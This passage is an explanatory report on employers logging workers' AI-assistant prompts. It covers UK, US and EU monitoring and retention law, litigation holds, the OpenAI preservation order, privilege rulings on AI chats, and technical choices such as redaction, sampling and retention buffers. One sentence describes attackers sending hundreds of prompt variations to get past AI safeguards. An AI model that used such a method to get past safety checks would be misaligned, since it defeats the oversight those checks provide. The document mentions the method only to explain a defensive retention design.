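If a system is on the market or in use before December 2027, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer that buys a scoring tool in 2027 could therefore use it for years without giving the notice required by the AI Act, although suppliers update cloud software so often that a significant change may trigger the duties sooner. The GDPR's notice and impact assessment requirements apply throughout.

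### The United Kingdom

Most of the analysis above also applies in Britain, which kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU and remains bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. The EU AI Act and German-style co-determination do not apply there.

The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. The ICO tells employers to define a clear purpose, use the least intrusive means, explain the monitoring in terms workers can understand and carry out an impact assessment where the risk is high. It also warns that consent is usually unsuitable because employers have more power than workers, and that people expect more privacy at home. The handler's company should consider that expectation, since the assistant records her prompts the same way wherever she works.

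British employment law also requires the company to have a fair reason and follow a fair procedure if it dismisses an employee over something in the log. Ms Coleman's managers learned that a good reason to search a work computer does not justify reading everything on it.

In July 2026 the UK government asked whether these rules were enough. Its consultation on workplace monitoring technologies, *Make Work Pay* (2026), cites a 2025 survey of managers in which one in three organisations monitored employees' digital activity. Estimates of how many employers monitor staff range from 20% to 85%, partly because surveys define monitoring differently. The government believes many employers don't clearly understand their existing duties, and proposes three ways to help.

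One option is a statutory code of practice. Breaking the code would not by itself give an employee a claim, but if she won a case for something like unfair dismissal and the employer had unreasonably ignored the code, the tribunal could increase her compensation by up to 25%. Ms Coleman's award of about £8,000 could have risen to about £10,000 at most. This seems a weak deterrent for a large company, and it would not help an employee whose manager reads her prompts but does not dismiss her.

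The government's strongest option is to require employers by law to consult and negotiate with unions or elected representatives. The two sides would have to try to agree, but the employer could go ahead if they failed. The consultation paper points out that companies often introduce monitoring gradually, through pilots and updates, which makes it hard to define when the duty begins. For example, a company may buy an AI assistant as a writing aid, start exporting its logs six months later and add a risk score the year after, both by changing a setting.

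The remaining option is guidance without legal force, which would be quick to update but easy to ignore. The government has not stated a preference and says that doing nothing is still possible. The proposals cover England, Wales and Scotland, because employment law is devolved in Northern Ireland. The consultation closed on 30 September, and *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* (Hodge, 2026) described the question as still open on 3 December.

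### Federal law in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law for employees. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in a report published by ABC News that workers using a machine issued by their workplace "should expect that there's some type of monitoring".

Two parts of a 1986 law set the main limits. The Wiretap Act forbids intercepting electronic communications as people send them, but allows it if one party has consented. Employers usually get this consent through a policy that staff accept when they join or sign in. The Stored Communications Act forbids unauthorised access to stored messages, with exceptions for whoever provides the service and for access that a user has authorised. A company that administers its own AI system and tells staff that it keeps their prompts will rarely violate either.

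The law treats private accounts differently. In 2008, a federal court in New York held that a fitness business had broken the Stored Communications Act by reading a former employee's personal email, using login details he had left on a company computer. An employer that used a saved password to open the handler's personal ChatGPT history would risk breaking the same law. Capturing her prompts with a browser extension as she typed them might count as interception instead, and the employer would need a policy that clearly covered personal accounts. Some states, including California, require the consent of everyone in a conversation.

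Government employees also have constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, but this has not prevented monitoring for work-related reasons. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a California police department's review of an officer's text messages on a work pager because the review had a legitimate work purpose and was not excessive in scope. The protection matters to more people as federal agencies adopt new monitoring tools. Arria (2026) reports in *AI Is Turbocharging Bosses' Efforts to Spy on Their Workers* that the Department of Agriculture hired the software company Palantir to track employees' return to the office.

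Federal labour law protects most private-sector employees, with or without a union, when they act together to improve their working conditions. An employer may not spy on this activity or give the impression of doing so. If the handler asks the assistant to draft a petition about the manager on behalf of her team, the law could well protect her request. It probably would not protect her private question about how to deal with him, because she is asking only for herself. Searching the log for the word "union" would carry a risk for the employer that searching for card numbers would not.

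How strictly the government enforces this ban depends partly on who is in office. In a 2022 memo, the top lawyer at the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the ban, proposed presuming intrusive electronic monitoring illegal if it would tend to discourage such activity. Her successor withdrew the memo in February 2025, but the underlying ban on spying remains.

### State laws in the United States

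New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to give notice of electronic monitoring. New York employers must tell new staff in writing, obtain their acknowledgement and post the notice where employees can see it. The fines are small, starting at $500 for a first offence in New York and rising to $3,000 for a third. The law doesn't require employers to explain why they monitor people or limit how long they can keep the results.

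New York also exempts systems that manage the type or volume of email or internet use, as long as they do not target an individual and serve only to maintain or protect the computer system. This exemption might cover a filter that blocks card numbers from everyone's prompts, but it would not cover a log that managers can search by name.

California comes closest to the European approach. Since January 2023, its consumer privacy law has fully covered employees of larger businesses. The handler's company would have to tell her what it collects, why, and how long it keeps the data, and she could ask to see, correct or delete her data, subject to exceptions. The company could collect and keep only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose. But California does not require the company to choose a legal basis in advance, and no works council can block the log.

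California's newer regulations cover automated decisions about matters such as pay, promotion and dismissal. They apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, and employers already using it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Employers must then notify employees before using it this way, and employees can ask how the system reached its result. A company may avoid these rules if a manager considers the software's score along with other information, but not if the manager simply approves whatever it recommends. The regulations also require a risk assessment for some monitoring, including automated analysis that infers an employee's performance or reliability from systematic observation.

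State legislators want to go further. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have restricted employers' reliance on automated systems in discipline and dismissal. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as promotion, discipline and dismissal, and has banned uses that discriminate. In July 2026, Arria described state legislatures as "scrambling" to respond to AI-driven surveillance. For now, an American company with staff in several states must either set different rules for each office or adopt one policy that meets the strictest state's law.

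### One log in different places

The table assumes that the handler's company is a private employer that records the text of prompts in an AI system it administers.

| Place | Before the company starts logging | Before someone reads or uses the text | What employees can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Legal basis, notice, and almost certainly an impact assessment | A use compatible with the stated purpose, and an exception for health or union data | Object, request a copy, complain to the regulator |
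| Germany, in addition | Agreement with the works council, if there is one, or a conciliation board's decision | Compliance with any limits in that agreement | Negotiate retention and access through the works council |
| France, in addition | Consultation of the social and economic committee in companies with 50 or more employees | Individual notice of the monitoring system | Ask a court, through the committee, to suspend a system introduced too early |
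| UK | Much the same as the EU's general rules | Much the same, plus a fair procedure before any dismissal | Request a copy, complain to the ICO, go to a tribunal after dismissal |
| US, federal law | Usually a policy that staff accept | No spying on employees' collective activity | Complain to the National Labor Relations Board, or sue over unlawful access |
| New York | Written notice, acknowledgement and a posted notice | No further step under the notice law | Report a missing notice to the state attorney general |
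| California, larger businesses | Notice with purposes and retention period, and sometimes a risk assessment | From January 2027, further notice if software effectively makes major decisions about staff | Ask to see, correct or delete data |

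## Legal duties to keep logs, and logs as evidence

Privacy law gives the claims handler's company reasons to delete what she types. Other laws can require it to keep some records for months or years, and once a lawsuit is likely, it must keep anything relevant. These rules are either unclear or narrower than a duty to store every prompt, though companies sometimes assume they have that duty.

### What American stockbrokers have to keep

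A broker-dealer is a firm that trades shares and other securities for customers or for itself. In the United States, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires these firms to preserve all communications they send or receive about their "business as such", including internal memos. They must keep most of these records for at least three years, as Saurack explains in *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026).

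Neither the SEC nor FINRA, the industry body that supervises broker-dealers, has decided whether a prompt is a communication. Diamond and Sheridan, in *AI Prompts and Responses*, give arguments for both answers. A prompt may be only an instruction to a program, like a spreadsheet formula, which nobody treats as a communication. But the prompt goes to an outside company whose staff may review some of it, and a long exchange with a chatbot can show how a firm reached a decision, as an internal memo would. The comparison with a memo is persuasive if an employee uses the AI to work out what to recommend to a customer, but much less so if she asks it to correct her spelling.

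The phrase "business as such" might also exclude some prompts, such as those about a firm's own compliance procedures. However, Diamond and Sheridan note that a federal court in Illinois rejected a broker-dealer's similar argument about text messages in February 2026. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, the industry body SIFMA has asked the SEC to exclude what people type into AI tools and what the tools return, which suggests that the present rule does not clearly exclude them. The SEC planned to propose clarifying or removing the phrase in October 2026, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026), but a proposal alone does not change the rule.

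In its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA lists monitoring AI tools among the practices that firms "may want to consider", and says this "may include storing prompt and output logs for accountability and troubleshooting". This is a suggestion about checking whether the tools work. Archive Intel reads it the same way in *What FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Means for AI and Recordkeeping*, although the company sells archiving software and would profit from a stricter reading. The belief that brokers must keep every prompt seems to come partly from FINRA's suggestion.

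FINRA is firmer about communications that reach customers. A firm that offers investors a chatbot must supervise and keep the conversations. If an adviser drafts an email with AI and sends it to a client, the firm must keep the email, but it is unsettled whether the firm must also keep the prompt and the rejected drafts. For AI agents, FINRA suggests in its next annual report that firms keep detailed activity logs and limit the agents' access to their systems, as Almazora reported on 7 December 2026 in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*.

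Many firms keep prompts anyway, on their lawyers' advice. In September 2022, the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 Wall Street firms, largely because staff had discussed business in text messages that the firms did not preserve. Diamond and Sheridan think the current SEC is unlikely to bring large cases over AI prompts, but a later one might. The present administration's term ends in January 2029, so a firm that deletes a prompt in December 2026 could face a different SEC before the three years end.

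If prompts were treated as communications, somebody would probably have to read some of them as well as store them, because FINRA's supervision rule requires firms to review a share of their employees' business correspondence. The GDPR recognises a legal duty to keep data only if it comes from EU or member state law, so a firm with staff in Frankfurt could not rely on a US rule as its legal basis for keeping their prompts. It would have to rely on its legitimate interests instead.

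### Health data and high-risk AI

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, applies to hospitals, doctors, health insurers and their contractors. Its Security Rule requires them to record and examine activity in computer systems that contain patients' data. If the claims handler worked for an American health insurer and her assistant could open medical files, the company would need to see who had opened which file, which a metadata log can usually show. The rule does not require the company to store the text of her question.

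People often cite a six-year retention period for these logs. HIPAA sets that period for written policies and required records of actions and assessments, but it does not mention audit logs by name. Some organisations keep the logs for six years to be safe. If a doctor copies an AI summary into a patient's chart, the summary becomes part of the medical record, and state law usually sets how long the hospital must keep it.

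The EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems that automatically record events, so that people can spot risks and check how the system is working. Employers and other organisations that use such a system must keep the logs they control for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. EU or national law, especially data protection law, can set a different period.

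An assistant that summarises claims files would not normally be high-risk, so this minimum would not apply to the handler's prompts. It would apply to a system that assesses risk or sets prices for individual customers in life and health insurance, and to AI software that her manager used to grade her from her prompts. The company would have to keep the grading software's logs, which could help her challenge a bad score. The Act specifies in detail what a log must contain only for certain biometric identification systems, so other systems' logs may or may not include the text.

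| Rule | What the organisation must keep | Minimum period | Does it cover every prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Communications about a broker-dealer's business | Three years for most | Undecided, though "every" is unlikely |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Records of activity in systems with patients' data | None stated for audit logs | No |
| EU AI Act | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | Six months, starting in December 2027 for employment systems | No |

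### Legal holds

A company that faces none of these rules must still preserve records relevant to a lawsuit once it reasonably expects one, whatever its normal deletion schedule. The instruction to stop deleting these records is called a legal hold.

Suppose the company deletes AI conversations after 30 days. On day 25, the client who received the wrong date writes that her lawyer will be in touch. The company has five days left to save the faulty summary. If employees can delete their own chats, the company should copy the summary at once, because asking them not to delete anything may not be enough.

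The hold covers only part of the company's logs. If the dispute involves only the handler and her manager, who each send about 20 prompts a day, the hold affects about 40 of the company's 200,000 new prompts a day, and many of those 40 will be irrelevant. A company unsure of what matters may keep everything, but it then has more to search and protect, and privacy law still applies to the logs outside the hold.

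If the handler later files a complaint against her manager and seems likely to sue, her question about how to deal with him becomes relevant too. Employees who have heard that the company deletes everything after 30 days may not realise that a dispute can lead it to keep logs for several years.

In American federal courts, the penalty for losing electronic records depends largely on why the company lost them. If it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them and nobody can replace them, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The harshest penalties, such as telling the jury to presume that the missing records were unfavourable, require a finding that the company meant to deprive its opponent of them. Ordinary deletion before anyone expected a dispute is generally safe, so a short retention period is lawful if the company can stop deleting records once it expects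 a dispute.

### The preservation order against OpenAI

A provider can also receive such an order in a lawsuit that doesn't involve its customers. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023, alleging that OpenAI had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. The court reasoned that even short-lived data could become important, and thought it was too early to decide whether the demand was proportionate (Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*).

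OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. The order required it to keep them for people with Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, and for most software developers who used its models. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the exceptions as ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and developers using a service that stores no prompts or answers. The order therefore applied to a small firm on the Team plan but not to a large insurer with ChatGPT Enterprise. It also applied to an employee who used a personal account to keep a private question out of her employer's log, even if she deleted the chat.

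The duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep much of the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and had to keep preserving the outputs of certain accounts, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could open the stored data.

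The news organisations then asked OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI proposed to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the news organisations' work. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. Removing names protects users only partly, because people describe themselves and others in what they type.

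The orders to preserve data and to produce it had different scopes, and OpenAI was right to say in October 2025 that storing the data did not mean giving it to the newspaper. But a company can only produce conversations it still has, so customers whose prompts OpenAI had never stored had the strongest protection.

### Lawyers, privilege and AI conversations

American law lets a party to a lawsuit withhold some relevant documents from the other side. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit, mainly to keep a lawyer's thinking private.

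Bradley Heppner, a company executive, tried to use both. Prosecutors accused him of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was the target of an investigation, he used the public version of Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, without his lawyers suggesting it. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that the prosecutors could read them.

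Judge Rakoff rejected Heppner's claim of attorney-client privilege for three reasons. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, Heppner could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy let it collect the conversations, train its models on them and disclose them to third parties. Third, he had not used Claude to get legal advice at his lawyers' direction. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. The judge also rejected the work-product argument, because Heppner had written the documents on his own and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy.

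Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) warns against reading the ruling to mean that using AI always destroys privilege. Rakoff wrote that Claude might have counted as something like the lawyers' agent if they had told Heppner to use it.

A week earlier, a federal court in Michigan had reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment discrimination case. The employee had no lawyer and had used ChatGPT to prepare her case. When the employer asked for her AI material, the court treated it as protected work product. The two decisions, which the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) contrasts, conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The federal civil rules protect material prepared for a lawsuit by "a party" as well as by her lawyer, so they can cover what a person without a lawyer prepares herself. Sharing a secret with any outsider can also end attorney-client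 privilege, whereas work-product protection usually survives unless the material goes to an opponent or is likely to reach one.

The rulings do not settle how courts will treat an enterprise AI system. An enterprise contract often forbids the provider from training on customers' data, which weakens Rakoff's argument about confidentiality. A company that pastes its lawyer's letter into such a system has a reasonable case that the letter remains privileged. If a manager asks the system for legal advice on his own initiative, the company has a weaker case that the exchange is privileged, because the system is not a lawyer.

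The handler would have more trouble than her company, because if she uses the company's AI assistant to prepare a claim against it, the company already has the text. American courts have faced a similar question about employees who write to their own lawyers from a work email account. In 2005, a bankruptcy court in New York suggested considering whether the employer banned personal use, whether it monitored the account, whether others had a right of access and whether the employee knew about the policies. A clear notice that administrators can read every prompt helps the company comply with monitoring law, but also makes it harder for the handler to argue that she expected her conversation to stay private.

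### Teams messages at BT's Dundee contact centre

The BT dismissals show how stored messages reach an employment tribunal, although they concerned Microsoft Teams chats between colleagues rather than AI prompts. Employment Judge Shepherd records in *Mr J Caird v British Telecommunications Plc* that BT dismissed 12 people, including the two whose awards Illingworth reported, after its investigators searched messages from 1 October 2024 to 9 January 2025 for worrying language.

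The search found three chats involving Jack Caird, a customer service adviser. In one, he had insulted a colleague as an "Arab", a nickname for supporters of the football club Dundee United. The colleague was a supporter. The manager who held the disciplinary hearing knew the nickname and dropped the charge, but the manager who heard the appeal revived it.

In another chat, Caird had shared an email about Islamophobia Awareness Month and written "cos thats what this nation needs right now". BT's managers took this as a hostile comment about Muslims. Caird said he was questioning the length of the campaign. His previous message, "a full month iy", supported this and was in the investigators' report, but neither manager took it into account. The appeal manager seemed surprised when someone pointed it out at the tribunal.

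They also held his colleagues' offensive replies against him, along with his failure to report them, although BT had never charged him with that. Shepherd found the dismissal unfair and awarded him £10,926.46. In the other case, according to PJH Law's *In Khokhar & Miller v British Telecommunications Plc*, two employees had supported a colleague's angry message that implied violence if taken literally. They also won. Vioque (2026) adds in *BT To Pay £58K To Staff Members Fired Over Chat Remarks* that BT had not trained staff to use the platform properly.

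The dismissal was unfair mainly because managers treated the search results as proof, never asked Caird for an explanation before starting disciplinary proceedings, and punished him for things outside the charges. An employer that searched AI prompts for offensive words could make the same mistakes. Shepherd did not find that BT was wrong to search the messages.

An AI-generated document played a small part in the case. The appeal manager recorded the appeal hearing, and Copilot turned the transcript into summary notes. The tribunal received the notes without the transcript. If the two sides had disagreed about what Caird said at the appeal, the notes would have been weak evidence, because nobody could have checked them against his words.

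### Discipline over the text of prompts

As of September 2026, Illingworth knew of no proven case of an employee being disciplined over prompts. The closest case he describes did not involve an employer's log. E. Kaloudi Tsikni, a Greek speaker without a lawyer, brought sexual harassment claims to a London tribunal and used ChatGPT to write her witness statement. The people she had accused then cited her use of ChatGPT as one of their arguments against her.

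A case about prompts could easily follow, since prompts are often stored in systems that employers already search. The issue might first come up as a minor detail in an ordinary dismissal, where a manager finds a prompt while looking for something else.

### Whom a log helps in court

BT's accusation against Caird and the best support for his defence came from the same set of messages. Caird had that support because the investigators had copied the message before the one they objected to. A company that keeps only the prompts its software flags would save space and protect some privacy, but it could delete the sentence that explains them. If it plans to discipline someone over a prompt, it should preserve the whole conversation as soon as it opens the case, and let the employee point out anything else that matters.

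The claims handler cannot know whether the log will help her. It could hurt her in a dispute with her manager or clear her of blame for the wrong date, although the company could still argue that she should have checked the summary.

Employers also have reason to be unsure whether a complete log would help them. It could show that a manager dismissed the handler for a serious error and had asked the assistant how to do so fairly. It could instead show that, two days after she complained about him, he asked for help finding a reason to dismiss her. She would have to learn that his prompt existed, or persuade the court to order a search for it, whereas the company could look through her conversations before the case began.

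## Recording less and deleting sooner

Few laws require a company to keep every prompt, so the claims handler's employer can largely choose how much of her text to record and when to delete it. It can reduce what it keeps at several points between when she types a prompt and when the last copy is deleted.

### Stopping data before it leaves

If the handler starts to type a client's diagnosis but deletes it after seeing a warning, it never reaches the AI provider or the company's log, and the company loses almost nothing it had a good reason to keep.

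AI providers now build such checks into their products. Microsoft (2025) announced a setting that stops Copilot from processing prompts that contain chosen kinds of sensitive data. A milder option, still in preview, only stops Copilot from searching the web for such a prompt, so that a passport number, for example, does not reach an outside service. Anthropic lets customers route every prompt from Claude's chat, Cowork and Claude Code through their own server, which allows or refuses the prompt before Claude answers.

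Warnings mainly help people protect the details they mark. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) describes ten people doing tasks with a chatbot. Without warnings, eight of them showed no sign of thinking about sensitive information and shared most of what was in their materials. When a panel marked the sensitive details, people began to disguise or remove them, but they made little effort to protect details the panel had missed. The sample is too small to estimate a rate, but employees may well assume an unmarked prompt is safe.

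People also get used to warnings. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a test of live warnings in chatbots, cites earlier research in which users paid less and less attention to repeated security messages. The handler writes about injuries all day, so she would see more warnings than most and might soon dismiss them without reading them.

A tool that blocks a prompt can also store its text. If the tool's alert includes a diagnosis from the prompt, the company has stored the information it meant to keep out. The company would do better to record only that the tool blocked health data, and when.

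### Keeping metadata or a verdict

A company that records only metadata has no logged prompts or responses to protect, search or hand over. But it can't trace errors like the wrong date in the claim summary, and a folder name can still reveal something an employee wanted to keep private.

A compromise between keeping metadata and keeping full text is to store a program's label for the text. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers for some business customers whose prompts it doesn't store. An employer could similarly store the label "contains health data" and delete the prompt, which would still show which departments need training. But nobody can check a label once the text has been deleted. If the software labelled the handler's question about her manager "possible threat", she couldn't show that the label was wrong, so the company should not use such labels against individuals.

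### Removing personal data before storage

Redaction means removing names, numbers and other personal details from text. A company can redact a prompt before the AI model receives it, which also keeps the details from the provider. Or it can redact only the logged copy, which leaves the model's answer unaffected.

In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested four redaction designs on 100 invented CVs containing 900 personal details. The design that used search patterns and the applicant's name caught 88.9% of the details. It missed only the names of the 100 referees, because a pattern can match the form of an email address but not an unknown name. The three designs that added a model trained to recognise names caught all 900 details. The fastest of these took about 13 milliseconds, while the AI model took more than nine seconds to answer.

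The software probably wouldn't get that perfect score in an office. All the CVs had the same layout, with names from short lists, and the software needed a list of exceptions because the model took "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) tested the detection of personal details in tidy text and in 560 short texts full of typos, abbreviations and missing punctuation. Presidio, Microsoft's widely used redaction tool, caught 89.3% of the details in the tidy text and 78.0% in the messy text. For place names, its score fell from 72.5% to 45.7%. Zafar and Nowaczyk counted a detail as caught even if the tool had marked only part of it, so real redaction would leave more personal information in the text than these scores suggest.

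The most sensitive details can be the hardest to redact. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five tools on 1,000 texts in 25 languages. Its high-sensitivity group included health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth.

| Test | Tool | Personal details caught |
|---|---|---|
| Yashwant and colleagues, identical CV layout | Search patterns and the applicant's name | 88.9% |
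| Yashwant and colleagues, identical CV layout | The same, plus a model that recognises names | 100% |
| Zafar and Nowaczyk, tidy text | Presidio | 89.3% |
| Zafar and Nowaczyk, messy text | Presidio | 78.0% |
| Vats and colleagues, high-sensitivity details | Presidio | 7% |
| Vats and colleagues, high-sensitivity details | GPT-4.1 | 74% |
| Vats and colleagues, high-sensitivity details | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% |

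Newer AI models would probably do better than the two in the table, though running one on every prompt costs more than a pattern search.

A prompt often contains several details, and one may be enough to identify someone. The messy texts contained about four each. If a tool has a 78% chance of catching each detail, independently of the others, it removes all four from 37% of texts (0.78⁴), and the other 63% are logged with at least one detail left.

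Redaction can also destroy evidence. If the software replaced every client number with the same word, the company could no longer see that the agent had read one number in Helen Ward's letter and opened another client's record. Yashwant and colleagues use numbered placeholders, so that the same value always gets the same label within a text. The log would then show that the agent read "client number 1" and opened the record for "client number 2". The company could still see the mistake, but not that the agent had swapped two digits.

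### Why context can still identify someone

The handler's question about the manager who keeps correcting her in front of the team contains no name. Even a tool that removed every name perfectly would leave it unchanged, but anyone in her department could guess who wrote it.

Strangers can often do the same with the help of AI. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 artificial interviews about AI at work, based on real people with public web pages, and removed direct identifiers. The best AI models, all using web search, named the right person in just under half of the interviews. Wen and Li then took a sample of the interviews in which models could identify the person, and masked names of people, places and organisations more thoroughly. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the sample.

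Those people were unusually easy to find because they had shared information about themselves publicly. Wen and Li could verify 43 matches in a collection of 1,250 real interviews, or 3.4%. The true share might be higher, since there is no published list of the interviewees' identities to check matches against.

The clues are often harmless individually but can identify someone when combined. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent 40 search histories from supposedly anonymous data released by the internet company AOL. They chose histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. The agent identified ten people whom the researchers could confirm from public records. In one case, it combined a specialised profession with local institutions and venues until only one person fitted.

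An employer has a much easier task than an agent searching the web, because it only has to choose among 10,000 employees and it knows who handles which claims and who reports to whom.

A company may also have older prompts stored under people's names. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) matched anonymous conversations to earlier ones whose authors they knew. They correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of about 30 software developers, and for up to about 10% of users of a general chatbot. In both cases they accepted a 10% rate of wrong matches for people who were not in the earlier data. Rewriting the prompts to hide names and personal style made almost no difference. The study was about AI providers, but an employer could use the same method. A company that starts to remove names from its log should therefore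 also delete last year's named log.

### Keeping a random sample

A company does not need to keep every conversation to learn how often its assistant makes mistakes. Keeping a random 1% of its 200,000 daily prompts would give it 2,000 a day, enough to estimate the rates of common errors and to check how many harmless prompts its detector flags.

A 1% sample is nearly useless for investigating a particular complaint, because there is a 99% chance that it doesn't include the faulty summary. It also misses most rare misuse. If there were 20 cases a day, it would catch about one every five days. The company would also still keep some of each employee's prompts, including about 50 of the handler's 5,000 a year, and possibly the one about her manager. It could remove the names from a sample meant only for measuring errors, although a question like hers might still identify the person who asked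 it.

The company should sample whole conversations rather than single prompts.

### A short buffer, with longer retention for selected text

A company can hold all text in a buffer for a short time and then keep only what a rule selects. Anthropic does this for safety checks on its strongest models. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it automatically deletes prompts and responses after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. It can keep flagged text for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*. Anthropic argues that it can't check each prompt and discard it at once because some attacks show up only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. An employer worried about theft spread over several days has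 a similar reason to use a buffer.

A company that receives 200,000 prompts a day and keeps all text for 180 days has 36 million prompts in storage. If it kept everything for seven days and only flagged prompts for the rest of the 180, it would have about 1.75 million, or roughly a twentieth as many. The first seven days would account for 1.4 million. The remaining 173 days would add about 349,000, at the 2,018 alerts a day from the earlier example.

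What the company loses depends on how long incidents take to come to light. Suppose that this takes 60 days on average and that the delays follow an exponential distribution, which means that an undiscovered incident is equally likely to come to light on any day, however old it is. If the company keeps all text for R days, the share of incidents whose text still exists on discovery is

1 − exp(−R/60)

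The 60 days, the shape of the distribution and the number of prompts are all invented.

| All text kept for | Prompts in storage | Incidents whose text still exists on discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.4 million | 11% |
| 30 days | 6 million | 39% |
| 90 days | 18 million | 78% |
| 180 days | 36 million | 95% |

Each extra month of retention helps less than the one before. Keeping prompts for 30 days instead of 7 adds 4.6 million stored prompts and preserves the text of another 28% of incidents. Keeping them for 180 days instead of 90 adds 18 million and preserves the text of another 17%.

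Keeping flagged text longer improves these figures only for the incidents that the software flags. If it flags 90% of misuse, deleting unflagged text after seven days and flagged text after 180 days preserves the text in about 87% of misuse cases. But a wrong date in a summary looks like any other date. If the software flags only 1% of such errors, the same rate as for harmless prompts, this design preserves the text in about 12% of those cases.

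Unflagged incidents are also the hardest to investigate because people discover them later. A reviewer may look at a flagged prompt within days, while the text is still in the buffer. An unflagged prompt goes unexamined until somebody outside the system notices a problem, and by then the text has usually been deleted.

The company can reduce this loss by keeping conversations that involve risky actions as well as those that trigger alerts. It could use metadata to identify and keep every conversation in which the assistant opened a client's file or an agent changed a client's record. If these made up 5% of prompts, or 10,000 a day, the total stored would rise to about 3.5 million prompts, less than a tenth of the full log. The company would have the text for 95% of the incidents in those conversations. The handler's afternoon question would be deleted after a week if she asked it in a separate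 conversation. In the original example, she asked it in the same window as the summary, so the company would keep both unless the software could separate them.

The calculation changes if clients notice errors only when they renew a policy each year, because even 180 days would then be too short. The company can check its old complaints for this before choosing a period. The flagged store would also grow several times over if the company kept the whole conversation around each alert, as it should when a prompt may lead to discipline. Fewer than 1 in 100 alerts in the example were correct, so most of that store would be innocent people's text, flagged because it mentions injuries, payments or other sensitive matters. Deleting each prompt as soon as a reviewer clears it would help.

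Claude Enterprise doesn't allow a seven-day buffer because its minimum retention period is 30 days. According to Anthropic, the period restarts whenever someone opens the chat, so if the handler looks up an old answer every few weeks, the whole chat is kept. When an administrator shortens the period, Anthropic immediately schedules all text older than the new limit for deletion, and nobody can recover it afterwards.

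### Separate deletion dates

A company can also delete the text of chats early and keep the metadata longer. It can then see who opened a client's file last year without storing a year of conversations. Claude Enterprise allows this because its Activity Feed keeps events for six years, no matter how soon the employer deletes the chats.

Microsoft Purview now has separate retention settings for Teams chats and Copilot conversations. Microsoft gives the example of deleting Teams chats after 90 days and Copilot conversations after 30. One setting used to cover both, so a company that needed to keep Teams messages for a year had to keep Copilot prompts for a year as well. Administrators can also set separate retention policies for Microsoft's Copilot products, for approved business AI such as ChatGPT Enterprise, and for other AI apps such as the consumer version of ChatGPT.

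According to a notice reposted by itelio, Purview's retention policies did not consistently cover all of Microsoft's Copilot apps until June 2026. A company may therefore have kept text it thought it had deleted, or lost text it meant to keep. A second policy with a longer retention period also prevents permanent deletion, as a legal hold does.

Keeping metadata after the text has been deleted can be unfair to employees. Five years later, the handler's company might still have a log entry showing that she approved the change to Peter Lang's record within two seconds, but no copy of what the screen had shown her. If the company deletes the text that could explain an entry, it should stop using that entry to judge her.

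### Deleting text by destroying a key

Deleting an old entry is hard because copies remain in backups and because removing an entry breaks a simple hash chain, the series of linked codes that reveals later changes to the log. Encryption can solve both problems.

The logging program encrypts each conversation with a separate key, a long random number needed to read the text, and stores the keys somewhere else. To delete a conversation, the company destroys its key. The encrypted text remains in the log and in every backup, but if the encryption is good, nobody knows a practical way to read it.

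To combine this with a hash chain, the program calculates the chain from the encrypted text:

c(i) = E(k(i), entry i)

h(i) = H(h(i−1), c(i))

Here E is the encryption method, k(i) is the key for entry i and c(i) is the encrypted entry. H is the hash function, as before. Destroying k(i) changes neither c(i) nor h(i), so an auditor can still check without a key that nobody has altered or removed an entry.

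Calculating the codes from the encrypted text protects short entries. If the program used the readable text, someone could guess what one had contained, calculate the code for the guess and see whether it matched.

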